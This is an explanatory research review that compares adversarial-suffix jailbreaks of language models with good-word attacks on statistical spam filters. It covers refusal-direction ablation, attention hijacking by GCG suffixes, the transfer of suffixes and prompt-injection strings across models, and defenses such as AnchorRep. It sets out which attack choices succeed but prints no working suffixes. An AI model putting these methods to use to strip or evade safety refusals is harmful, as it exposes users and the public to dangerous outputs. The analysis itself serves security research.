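The weights in r apply to activations, which the model computes from all the tokens together. A suffix's effect therefore depends on the request it is attached to, whereas a good word lowers the score of any message by the same amount.

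### One direction or several

Refusal may involve more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages. They found cones of them, in which any mixture of a few basic directions also controls refusal. They also found directions that work independently, so removing one doesn't change the effect of the other.

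Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removed directions from the weights of Qwen models and counted how often the edited models gave harmful answers. Removing one direction, the difference between averages, worked 51% of the time on Qwen3 4B but only 7% on the 8B version and 6% on the 14B. Removing three directions, found by a different method, raised the 8B figure to 62%, but removing five from the 14B model achieved only 19%. Size probably doesn't fully explain these differences, because removing one direction worked 65% of the time on Qwen 2.5 7B, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

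Other experiments suggest that different directions can still have much the same effect on refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of refusals for incomplete and impossible requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing a single direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

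Several directions could still be combined in a weighted sum. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tried to predict from a Qwen model's activations whether it would refuse or comply after someone had written the start of its answer for it. The best difference between averages had an AUC of 0.73, and logistic regression on the same activations had an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The paper concludes that refusal is not a separable linear feature.

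But logistic regression is also a weighted sum, and the same type of classifier as the maximum entropy filter. It fits all its weights together, while the difference between averages sets each weight separately, much as naive Bayes does with words. The result may only show that averaging is a poor way to choose the weights. The result is also noisy because there were just 70 examples.

A more serious problem for the comparison with spam is that a model may register harm without refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different tokens. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that three well-known jailbreaks affected the two signals differently:

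| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a handwritten role-play prompt | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | Negative | Active |
| CodeAttack, which presents the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

None of these is an optimized suffix, but PAIR still counts against the view that the refusal direction fully explains jailbreaks, because it can succeed while the refusal signal is active. By contrast, a spam filter has one score, and a message can get through only by lowering it.

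The refusal signal may be so concentrated because of how developers train refusals. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a small OLMo model and traced this concentration to the repetitive openings of the refusals used in training. More varied openings spread the signal over more directions and made it harder to remove.

### How a suffix takes attention away from the request

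Unlike good words added to spam, a suffix can also weaken the effect of the harmful words themselves. Language models combine information from different tokens through components called attention heads. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far, so more attention to the suffix leaves less for other tokens. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal. These heads normally attended to the harmful request, but they attended to the optimized suffix when it was present, and their contribution dropped sharply.

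Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how a suffix sways a model, using 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B. In successful attacks, they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to particular parts of the text. Almost every attack failed when they blocked the flow to the template tokens just before the reply. They also copied the attention output at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

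The suffix does more than produce an agreeing opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote that opening for the model, blocking the same flow still defeated most of the attacks. They also measured how much the suffix contributed to the attention output at the last template token. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the alternatives, which included random words, historical facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. Suffixes that contributed more also tended to work on more requests, with a moderate correlation of 0.55.

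Ben-Tov and colleagues provide the best evidence that the influence of the user's text on the template tokens matters to the attack. When they scaled down the strongest 1% of the text's contributions to those tokens, the attack success rate fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, while scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that other jailbreaks also reduce attention to the harmful request. But the harm signal may remain. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that handwritten-style jailbreak templates strongly suppressed one group of attention heads in Llama 3 70B while another group continued to signal harm. The same added text pushed the two groups in opposite directions, so no single weight could describe its effect.

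An optimized string doesn't always have to draw attention away from the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, used GCG to optimize strings placed in front of the request. In most layers, attention stayed mainly on the request even when the attack succeeded. They measured attention from the reply tokens instead of the template tokens, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, attention capture looks more like a common feature of suffixes than a requirement for jailbreaking.

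### Whether more text helps

Adding more good words always helps a message get past a linear filter. The nearest test on a language model's internals is in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which detects harmful prompts with a weighted sum of the activations at the last token. Adding 50 harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by only 1.3 points, and adding 200 lowered it by 4.8.

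This makes the model look much harder to sway by dilution than a spam filter, but the comparison favors the model. The test used harmless text in general rather than tokens chosen for their effect on the detector, and words that weren't chosen that way didn't help spammers either. The test also measured a separate detector, not the model's own refusals.

The three suffixes that Zou and colleagues joined provide a more direct test, since each already worked on its own. The table gives the percentage of requests that each approach broke. The last column counts a request as broken if any separate suffix or the joined version worked.

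| Target | One suffix | Three joined | Any of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 29.1 | 24.2 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 37.6 | 38.4 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 66.0 |

If these suffixes were lists of good words and the targets were linear filters, the last two columns would be identical. The joined list would lower the score at least as much as any of its parts, so it would get every message past the filter that any one part could. The GPT-3.5 results come fairly close to this pattern. On GPT-4, the joined suffix did worse than the single suffix in the table and more than ten percentage points worse than another of its parts, which reached 34.5% alone. The gap between the two columns is largest for PaLM 2, but Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies from it per attempt, so some of the advantage of trying several suffixes could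 be luck.

These figures show that the suffixes' effects on attack success don't simply add up, but their effects on refusal still might. GPT-4 often asked for clarification, so the three suffixes together might have discouraged refusal more than one alone while making the request too confusing to answer. We can't tell from the published success rates, because they don't separate refusals from requests for clarification.

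A single suffix contains less redundancy. *Mask-GCG* (2025) learned which tokens a suffix didn't need and found that about 83% had a high impact. It could remove 7.5% of the tokens, or one or two out of 20, without reducing the attack's success.

### Whether order matters

The early filters treated a message as a bag of words, recording which words it contained but not where. Moving the good words from the end to the beginning therefore could not change how a filter classified the message. Eddoubi and colleagues tested the equivalent move on five open models of about 7 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. They optimized GCG strings as either suffixes or prefixes and tried each string in both positions. If position made no difference, trying the second position would never produce a jailbreak for a request where the first had failed.

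When they attacked the same model they had used for optimization, the second position added up to 6 percentage points for suffixes and up to 16 for prefixes. Much larger differences appeared when they moved suffixes to Vicuna from other models:

| Suffix optimized on | Vicuna broken with string at the end (%) | Broken only with string at the front (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 49 |
| Mistral | 19 | 44 |
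| Qwen 2.5 | 15 | 37 |
| DeepSeek | 25 | 36 |

Trying a second position also gives the attack a second attempt. If the replies varied from run to run, chance could explain a gain of a point or two, but it can't plausibly explain 49 points. Position clearly matters, at least on Vicuna. It made almost no difference for strings transferred from another model to Llama 2 or Qwen, because those attacks nearly always failed in both positions.

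Eddoubi and colleagues moved each string without shuffling its tokens, so their results don't show how much the order of those tokens matters. The results do complicate the attention explanation. A suffix sits right next to the template tokens that Ben-Tov and colleagues found to be critical, yet many of the strings that failed on Vicuna in that position succeeded at the start of the request.

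## Attacks made without access to the target

A spammer who can't send test messages has to guess which words a filter treats as legitimate. Lowd and Meek tried three ways of guessing, all with material that anyone could download. The simplest was to pick random words from a dictionary. The second was to take the most common words in a collection of ordinary English. The third, which they called a frequency ratio attack, ranked each word by

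frequency in ordinary English ÷ frequency in spam

and took the words at the top. The ordinary English came from Reuters news articles of 1987, the written and spoken parts of the British National Corpus, and a list of the most common words in 1992 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The spam came from a public archive.

### Guessing the good words

Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because their average weight was positive in both filters. Adding 132 of them would have put the median blocked message twice as far above the naive Bayes filter's threshold. Lowd and Meek's explanation was that spam already made up most email and often contained random words, so a random word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail.

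The other two methods worked. The table gives the number of added words that would get the median blocked message past each filter.

| Source of English | Common words, naive Bayes | Common words, maximum entropy | Frequency ratio, naive Bayes | Frequency ratio, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
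| Usenet | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

The frequency ratio does so much better because it is close to how the filter weights words. A naive Bayes weight is the logarithm of a very similar ratio, and a spammer who had the filter's training messages could have calculated every weight exactly. The public collections were a rough substitute for those messages, and two of them were 12 and 17 years old at the time of the test.

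These counts are estimates based on the typical weight of the words on each list, and some exceed the number of words on the list. For example, the Usenet frequency ratio list had only 250 words, but the estimate for naive Bayes was 257. Even on the best lists, the average word was only about a third as strong as the average good word in the filter, so the lists must have included many weak or even spammy words.

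The order of the four sources in the frequency ratio columns is exactly reversed between the two filters. Reuters was the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, even though both filters were trained on the same messages. Lowd and Meek did not explain this, but rare words are a likely reason. A word that appears a few times in the news and once in the spam archive gets a high ratio. Naive Bayes gives large weights to words that appear only a few times in its training messages, if every appearance is in the same kind of mail. The maximum entropy filter's training keeps a word's weight near zero unless there is a lot of evidence for it. The Usenet list contained only common words to begin with, which would make it work better against that filter.

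Lowd and Meek's headline figure of 150 words or fewer assumes that the spammer picks the right source of words for each filter, which he can't identify without feedback. If he had to use one list against both filters, he would do best with spoken English or Usenet and might need about 256 words.

An earlier experiment gave a starker example of an attack that worked on only one filter. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu padded a very short spam message with common English words, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words. With 100 added words, the filter SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and the rest as unsure. A second filter, CRM114, blocked every version, even those with 400 added words, and the padding tended to raise the message's spam score. Wittel and Wu suspected that CRM114 had found suspicious sequences among the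 added words. They tested only one spam message and trained the two filters differently, so the cause is uncertain.

### The price of lacking access

A spammer with access to the filter could find much better words. Lowd and Meek's best active attacks, which used this access, needed 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy, after more than 60,000 test messages in each case. The best passive attacks, made without access, needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, or about four times and nearly 17 times as many.

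Which filter was easier to beat therefore depended on whether the attacker had access to it. If this generalizes to language models, a model's resistance to suffixes found on other models is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker with access to it.

A spammer could also make up for poor guesses by adding more words. An attacker whose suffix fails to transfer can't rely on adding more suffixes, because combining them sometimes makes the attack worse. For language models, the main effect of lacking access is a lower success rate.

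### Why attacks transfer

Later researchers studied transfer mainly on images and malware. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried an attack that requires no surrogate model. They averaged the images in each of two classes, subtracted one average from the other, and shifted every image along the difference. On handwritten 3s and 7s, this reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a deep neural network's from 99.3% to 43%. The accuracy of a convolutional network, a type designed for images, fell only from 99.9% to 76%.

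The frequency ratio attack works in nearly the same way. The average of a yes/no word feature is how often the word occurs, so both attacks compare the averages of two classes and move an input from one toward the other. Tramèr and colleagues proved that such a shift will make a more complex model misclassify some inputs if the model's last layer separates the classes roughly along the line between their averages and its earlier layers preserve the direction of the shift. The convolutional network's earlier layers did not preserve that direction.

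They also built a case in which transfer fails. They changed two pixels in each image so that the product of their values was negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. A linear classifier can't use this product, but a quadratic one can, and it came to rely on it. Before the alteration, more than 60% of attacks had transferred between the two models. Afterward, both were still easy to fool, but the change that fooled one had no effect on the other. If CRM114 did rely on word sequences, its resistance to SpamBayes's good words would be a naturally occurring example of the same failure to transfer.

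Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack's effect carries over. Suppose that an attacker makes a change of fixed size in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. The rise in the target's loss is then approximately

size of the change × size of the target's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

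If the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is 1, the attack works as well as if the attacker had the target itself. At 0.5 it loses half its effect, and at 0 it loses all of it. In a linear filter, the gradient of the score is the list of word weights, so the cosine measures how similarly two filters weight words. A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if it had been trained on different examples. An attack on a highly variable surrogate may exploit a quirk that no other model has. Simpler surrogates vary less, and Demontis and colleagues found that they usually produced attacks that transferred better.

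*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the right answer well but are brittle and make no sense to people. Zou and colleagues point out that this could explain transfer, because well-trained models are likely to learn the same patterns even if their designs differ. Good words fit this description only in part. They predict legitimate mail and anyone can add them, but people can understand why they work. Suffixes usually look like gibberish, so they are a better match for patterns that make no sense to people.

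On all three accounts, an attack should transfer when the surrogate and the target respond to the same things. Demontis and colleagues note that transfer also depends on how vulnerable the target is, whatever surrogate the attacker uses.

### The 2023 transfer results

Zou and colleagues designed their suffixes to transfer. They optimized each one on 25 harmful requests and several models, summing the losses so that a token swap had to help overall. They added each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They optimized two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, an open model, and a third on those plus two versions of Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on 388 new requests.

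The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded. The second column gives the results when the researchers only asked the model to start its reply with "Sure, here's". In the last column, a request counts as successful if any of the three suffixes worked on its own or if all three worked when joined together.

| Target | Request alone | Asking for "Sure, here's" | Better Vicuna suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any |
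|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. Its overview gives higher figures, counting success with any suffix: 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. All five targets are now obsolete, so the results matter mainly as the first demonstration that an attacker could break commercial chatbots with strings found entirely on other models. The spam work's claim that a passive attacker can succeed with material gathered elsewhere held for four of the five targets. The exception was Claude 2, where the suffixes worked on about eight of 388 requests.

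The choice of surrogate seems to have mattered as much as it did for spam. Suffixes found on Vicuna alone hardly worked on Claude 1, while the one found on both Vicuna and Guanaco got it to comply with more than a third of the requests. That suffix did slightly worse on GPT-4 than the better Vicuna suffix. But Zou and colleagues made only one suffix with Guanaco, so some of the difference could be due to luck in the search.

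Trying several suffixes on GPT-4 helped less than it would have if each had succeeded independently of the others. In that case, at least one of the better Vicuna suffix, the Guanaco suffix and the joined suffix would have worked on about 65% of requests. Even with the fourth string included, at least one worked on only 46.9%.

### Vicuna as a copy of ChatGPT

The suffixes worked best on GPT-3.5, which Zou and colleagues thought was probably related to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers. In research on images, attacks transfer much better between a model and a copy trained on its outputs than between unrelated models. Vicuna was like a substitute spam filter trained on the target filter's own verdicts, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer had only old news articles and Usenet posts.

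They proposed testing the idea with copies of other chatbots. In one experiment, they used LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs as surrogates. Averaged over a group of targets, the resulting suffix transferred better than those from their other surrogates, but this average doesn't show that it worked especially well on Claude.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) made a copy of Llama 2 Chat by fine-tuning the base model, which had no safety training, on the chat model's answers. The copy was almost as good as the original at refusing plain requests. On average over five sets of requests, 0.2% of the copy's answers were harmful, compared with none of the original's. But GCG suffixes broke the copy within the first few steps of the search, while the original was much harder to break. Training on another model's outputs can therefore pass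 on its refusals without its resistance to suffixes, and an attacker who practices on a copy may find suffixes that are too weak for the original.

### Too much optimization

Zou and colleagues found that suffixes transferred less well when the search ran too long. In a 500-step run on the four surrogates, success on other models rose during the first half, as the loss fell, and then declined even though the loss kept falling slowly. They took this as a sign that the suffix had begun to overfit to peculiarities of the surrogates.

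Demontis and colleagues describe this problem for complex surrogates. It also conflicts with a rule of thumb from image research, which they endorse, that attacks transfer better when the surrogate gets the answer wrong with more confidence. A suffix attacker who follows the rule will do well at first and then worse. The surrogate's loss doesn't show when to stop, so the attacker needs at least one other model to test on.

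### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 attack on a wider range of targets. They used the three sets of surrogates that had worked best for Zou and colleagues, made three suffixes with each, and tried them on 13 open models. They measured how much the suffixes raised the attack success rate compared with the plain request, as scored by a trained classifier.

The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average rise was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling. Suffixes did not reliably transfer even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

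They don't think this contradicts the 2023 results, and part of the gap comes from how transfer was measured. Zou and colleagues reported the best of three suffixes for each open model, while Meade and colleagues reported the average of three. They also used more varied requests, because 25 of those in the original collection contain the word "bomb". But neither difference can reconcile a result of zero with reliable transfer.

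The targets differed mainly in how their developers had trained them to refuse. The most resistant models had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, a method called preference optimization, while models that had only learned to imitate good answers were much more vulnerable. Meade and colleagues tried suffixes from 21 sets of surrogates on both kinds, and almost nothing transferred to the two preference-optimized models in that comparison, Llama 2 7B and a version of Starling. This difference resembles the target's own vulnerability in Demontis and colleagues' formula more than a mismatch with the surrogate.

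Attacking those models directly was hard too. Three suffixes optimized on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only four percentage points on average. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, so a longer one might have done better. Zou and colleagues did better on the 7B version, where a suffix optimized on the model itself worked on 84% of new requests. The judges and requests differed, but a gap between 84% with access and zero without it still suggests that lacking access can hurt an attacker far more than it did with spam.

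### Transfer to other requests

A suffix can also transfer to a new request on the same model, which is much easier. When Meade and colleagues optimized suffixes on 25 requests for models trained only by imitation, the suffixes did even better on 25 new requests from the same collection. They worked about as well on requests for hate speech and on controversial topics, which were quite different from the originals, but less well on one other collection. The requests were all of similar length, so the suffixes might not work as well on longer ones.

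A list of good words that gets one spam message past a linear filter will also work on any other message that scores no further above the threshold, whatever its topic. If refusal works similarly, a suffix's success on a new request should depend mainly on how strong the request's refusal signal is and how much the suffix weakens it. The request's similarity to the one used to find the suffix should matter little.

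*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* tested this with 100 harmful requests. For each request, it optimized 100 suffixes by starting GCG from different random seeds, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. This gave 990,000 combinations of suffix and request for each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. A language model judged the replies, and in a check it agreed with people 98.65% of the time.

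The similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. The refusal signal, the push and the change in the activations in other directions, all measured inside the model, together explained far more.

| Model | Variation explained by similarity of requests (%) | Variation explained by the three measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.8 | 68.8 |
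| Llama 2 | 3.5 | 59.2 |
| Vicuna | 0.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.8 | 19.4 |

The suffix's push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own refusal signal mattered more. Some suffixes failed on the request they had been optimized for but worked on others. A spammer would expect this, since some messages score further above the filter's threshold than others, but it would be surprising if each suffix were specific to one request.

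The study also tested whether changing the refusal signal changes the result. Across ten rewordings of each request, versions with a stronger signal were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2). Requests therefore differ in other ways that matter, and on Llama 3.2 the three measurements leave most of the variation unexplained.

This is one of the better predictions from the spam work, at least for models that suffixes can break. It does not cover transfer to another model, where the outcome depends on a different set of weights.

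### Transfer that works in one direction

The same study tested suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen and suffixes from Qwen on Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 was harder to jailbreak, and its suffixes transferred better. Very few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2.

Similarity between the models can't explain this, because it is the same in both directions. In Demontis and colleagues' formula, the cosine is also the same in both directions, but the size of the gradient depends on which model is the target, and any attack has more effect on a more vulnerable target. A suffix may also have to be stronger to work on Llama 3.2, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. On Qwen, the three measurements had similar effects on the success of Llama 3.2's suffixes and Qwen's own.

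Optimizing a suffix on the surrogate that is hardest to attack doesn't reliably make it transfer, though. Meade and colleagues optimized suffixes on six preference-optimized models, individually and in pairs, and found no consistent transfer to other models from any of them.

### Within and between model families

Newer commercial models have been much harder to attack with prompts developed on small open models. The clearest evidence comes from Hofer and colleagues, who tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. They counted an attack as successful if the model carried out the hidden instruction, for example by sending a message. A program checked the outcome, so no judge had to interpret a reply. The success rates aren't directly comparable with those for jailbreaks, because ignoring hidden instructions, which the model may have been trained to do, is different from refusing a harmful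 request.

Hofer and colleagues used GCG to optimize tokens on both sides of the hidden instruction. They optimized all the strings on Qwen3-4B, some for one task and others for many tasks at once, and then tried them on seven other models. They included only cases in which the attack had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Target | Optimized for one task (%) | Optimized for many tasks (%) |
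|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the surrogate | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

Within the Qwen family, the attacks kept much of their effectiveness, even on a model almost 60 times larger. The version that reasons at length before answering was somewhat more resistant. Outside the family, they almost always failed, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception.

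Strings optimized for many tasks were weaker on Qwen3-4B but transferred better. On Qwen3-32B, they kept about three quarters of their success rate, compared with two fifths for the single-task strings. Transfer across tasks and transfer across models therefore seem to be connected. A string that has to work on many tasks can't depend as heavily on the details of one, and it may also depend less on the details of one model. Optimizing on 25 requests at once probably helped Zou and colleagues' suffixes for the same reason.

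Even modest access to the target helped on GPT-5. TAP, which rewrites its text based on the target's responses, succeeded in 4.7% of attempts in its best version, while transferred GCG strings succeeded in less than 1%. Over four separate runs, TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks. Access accounts for only part of the gap, because TAP is also a different kind of attack and beat GCG on Qwen3-4B too.

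### Whether similarity causes transfer

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured similarity between models directly. Their main measure, centered kernel alignment, compares how two models internally arrange the same prompts relative to one another. It is close to 1 when the arrangements match and close to 0 when they have little in common.

Among models in the same family, greater similarity went with more transfer of GCG suffixes, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models tended to have slightly less transfer. Three other measures of similarity showed the same reversal. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that suffixes transfer because models share internal structure, but the results between families are hard to reconcile with this. Perhaps differences in vulnerability between families outweigh the effect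 of similarity. Whatever the reason, an attacker can't pick a good surrogate for a target from another family by similarity alone.

AnchorRep is also a defense based on the similarity theory. It trains a small add-on to a model so that the model arranges harmful prompts differently from a second model, the anchor. The training also steers harmful prompts toward refusal and keeps harmless answers much as they were. It uses 30 harmful prompts and no suffixes.

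Wertheizer and colleagues tested five defended models on 2,000 attacks from 20 source models. At most 1.1% of the transferred suffixes worked on any of them. The rate fell most on Mistral 7B, where it had been 36% before the defense. Transfer between requests on Mistral also fell, from 51.3% to 1.8%. Without the defense, suffixes from early in the search had transferred between requests about as well as fully optimized ones, so the overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw may affect only transfer between models.

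One of their own experiments weakens the case that lower similarity stopped the attacks. When they removed the similarity term from Mistral's training and kept the rest, no transferred suffix worked. The model remained about twice as similar to the anchor on harmful prompts as it was after the full training, so transfer can stop without such a large drop in similarity. However, refusals of harmless requests rose by 32.4 percentage points instead of 4.1. The similarity term seems to have limited the side effects of training the model to refuse.

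Wertheizer and colleagues also ran five attacks directly on the defended models, with full access to their weights. They call this an adaptive test, though the attacks already existed and weren't designed to target AnchorRep's weak points. The defense lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations of attack and model and raised it in none. It lowered GCG's success rate by 32 to 36 percentage points on three models and by 12 on a fourth, but didn't change it on Llama 3.

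Other attacks remained more effective. One that alters the numbers representing each token still worked 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models, but it requires access to the model's internals. TAP's success rate on Llama 3 fell only from 50% to 42%. TAP needs only the target's replies, so an attacker who can query the defended model doesn't have to rely on transfer.

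## How many queries an attacker needs

A spammer with an account on the target email service can send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. The programmer John Graham-Cumming had proposed sending thousands of copies of a spam message, each with a few random words added. Lowd and Meek pointed out that the spammer learns very little from this if the filter blocks every copy. A good word may lower a message's spam score but still leave it above the threshold, and the spammer sees only that the message was blocked.

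Their solution was to test words on a message that the filter only just blocks. To find one, the spammer starts with a legitimate message that passes and changes it one word at a time, first removing the words that don't appear in the spam, then adding words from the spam until the filter blocks the result. The last two versions differ by a single word, and the threshold lies between their scores.

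Suppose the threshold is 4 and the last two versions score 3.9 and 4.3. The spammer adds each word in the dictionary to the second version in turn. A word with a weight of −0.5 brings the score down to 3.8, so the message passes and the spammer adds the word to the list. A word with a weight of −0.2 leaves the score at 4.1, so the spammer misses it, but such a word would help little anyway. The method fails if the word that separates the two versions has an unusually large weight, because no single good word can then bring the score below the threshold. Lowd and Meek found this to be rare, and the spammer can start again from another pair of messages.

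They called this the First-N attack, because it stops after finding a set number of good words. Their Best-N attack looks for the strongest ones. It finds spammy words by adding words to the version that only just passes, then adds those spammy words to the blocked version to make the test harder. Adding a spammy word with a weight of +1.0 raises the blocked version's score to 5.3, so only a good word with a weight below −1.3 can get it through. Repeating this with different spammy words separates the best good words from the rest, but every round takes many more test messages.

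### Words against queries

Lowd and Meek ran both attacks 100 times on each filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table compares these attacks with the best passive ones. The word counts show how many words were needed to get the median blocked message through.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
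| Best passive | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The first few thousand queries save far more words per query than later ones. Against naive Bayes, First-N needs 53 fewer words than the passive list, at about 58 queries per word saved. Best-N saves another 30 words, but each takes almost 2,000 queries. Against maximum entropy, First-N takes 33 queries per word saved and Best-N takes about 5,900 for each additional word. A spammer would use Best-N only if short padding were very valuable.

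The maximum entropy filter was weak because its weights were extreme, so Lowd and Meek trained another version with smaller weights. Attacks on this version needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but it was still easier to attack than naive Bayes.

### What Lowd and Meek proved about linear filters

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker can always find a disguise close to the minimal adversarial cost with a reasonable number of queries. They counted a number as reasonable if it is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. This rules out a number that doubles with every added feature. They proved two results for linear classifiers, one for continuous features and one for yes/no features.

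With continuous features, the attacker can find a disguise whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any ε above zero. If ε is 0.01, the cost is at most 1% above the minimum. The proof uses the fact that the lowest-cost disguise changes only one feature. If changing feature A lowers the score by 3 per unit of cost and changing feature B lowers it by 2, the attacker can replace any change to B with a change to A that lowers the score equally at less cost. The attacker therefore only has to find the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

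To measure the features' relative weights, the attacker finds a point very close to the boundary, moves a known distance away from it, and then changes each feature separately until the verdict flips. If one feature has to move 2 units and another has to move 8, the first has four times the weight. Each search repeatedly halves the interval that contains the flip. Ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold, so greater precision requires few extra queries.

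This doesn't work on a spam filter that records only whether a word is present, because a word can't be partly present. Lowd and Meek proved that with yes/no features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their proof turns a well-known hard problem, subset sum, into a question about a filter. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.5, all the others have whole-number weights, and the threshold is 9. The word with weight 0.5 can change the verdict only if the weights of some combination of the other words add up to exactly 9, and deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset sum problem.

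The attacker doesn't need to know all that, however. If every change costs the same, an attacker can always get within a factor of two of the minimum using a polynomial number of queries, without learning all the weights. The search starts from the legitimate message and treats it as the ideal spam message with a lot of changes. It then repeats two steps for as long as the message still passes:

1. Undo any single change that isn't needed.
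2. Replace any two changes with one new one.

Lowd and Meek showed that this can't get stuck at more than twice the minimum. Suppose the best disguise makes m changes. Together they lower the score by at least the gap between the ideal message and the threshold, so at least one of them lowers it by gap ÷ m or more. Now suppose the search has stopped at a message with more than 2m changes. None of them can be undone, so if the attacker leaves one out, the others lower the score by less than the gap. There are at least 2m others, enough for m pairs, and at least one pair must lower the score by less than gap ÷ m. Replacing that pair with the strong change from the best disguise would give a passing message with one change fewer, so the search would not have stopped. (The full proof also deals with changes that appear in both messages.)

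In the experiments, the search came well within a factor of two of the minimal adversarial cost. The table gives the number of queries the search took over 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list.

| Words available to the spammer | Naive Bayes: median | Naive Bayes: maximum | Maximum entropy: median | Maximum entropy: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
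| 1,000 most common | 25,000 | 656,000 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 23,000 | 755,000 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

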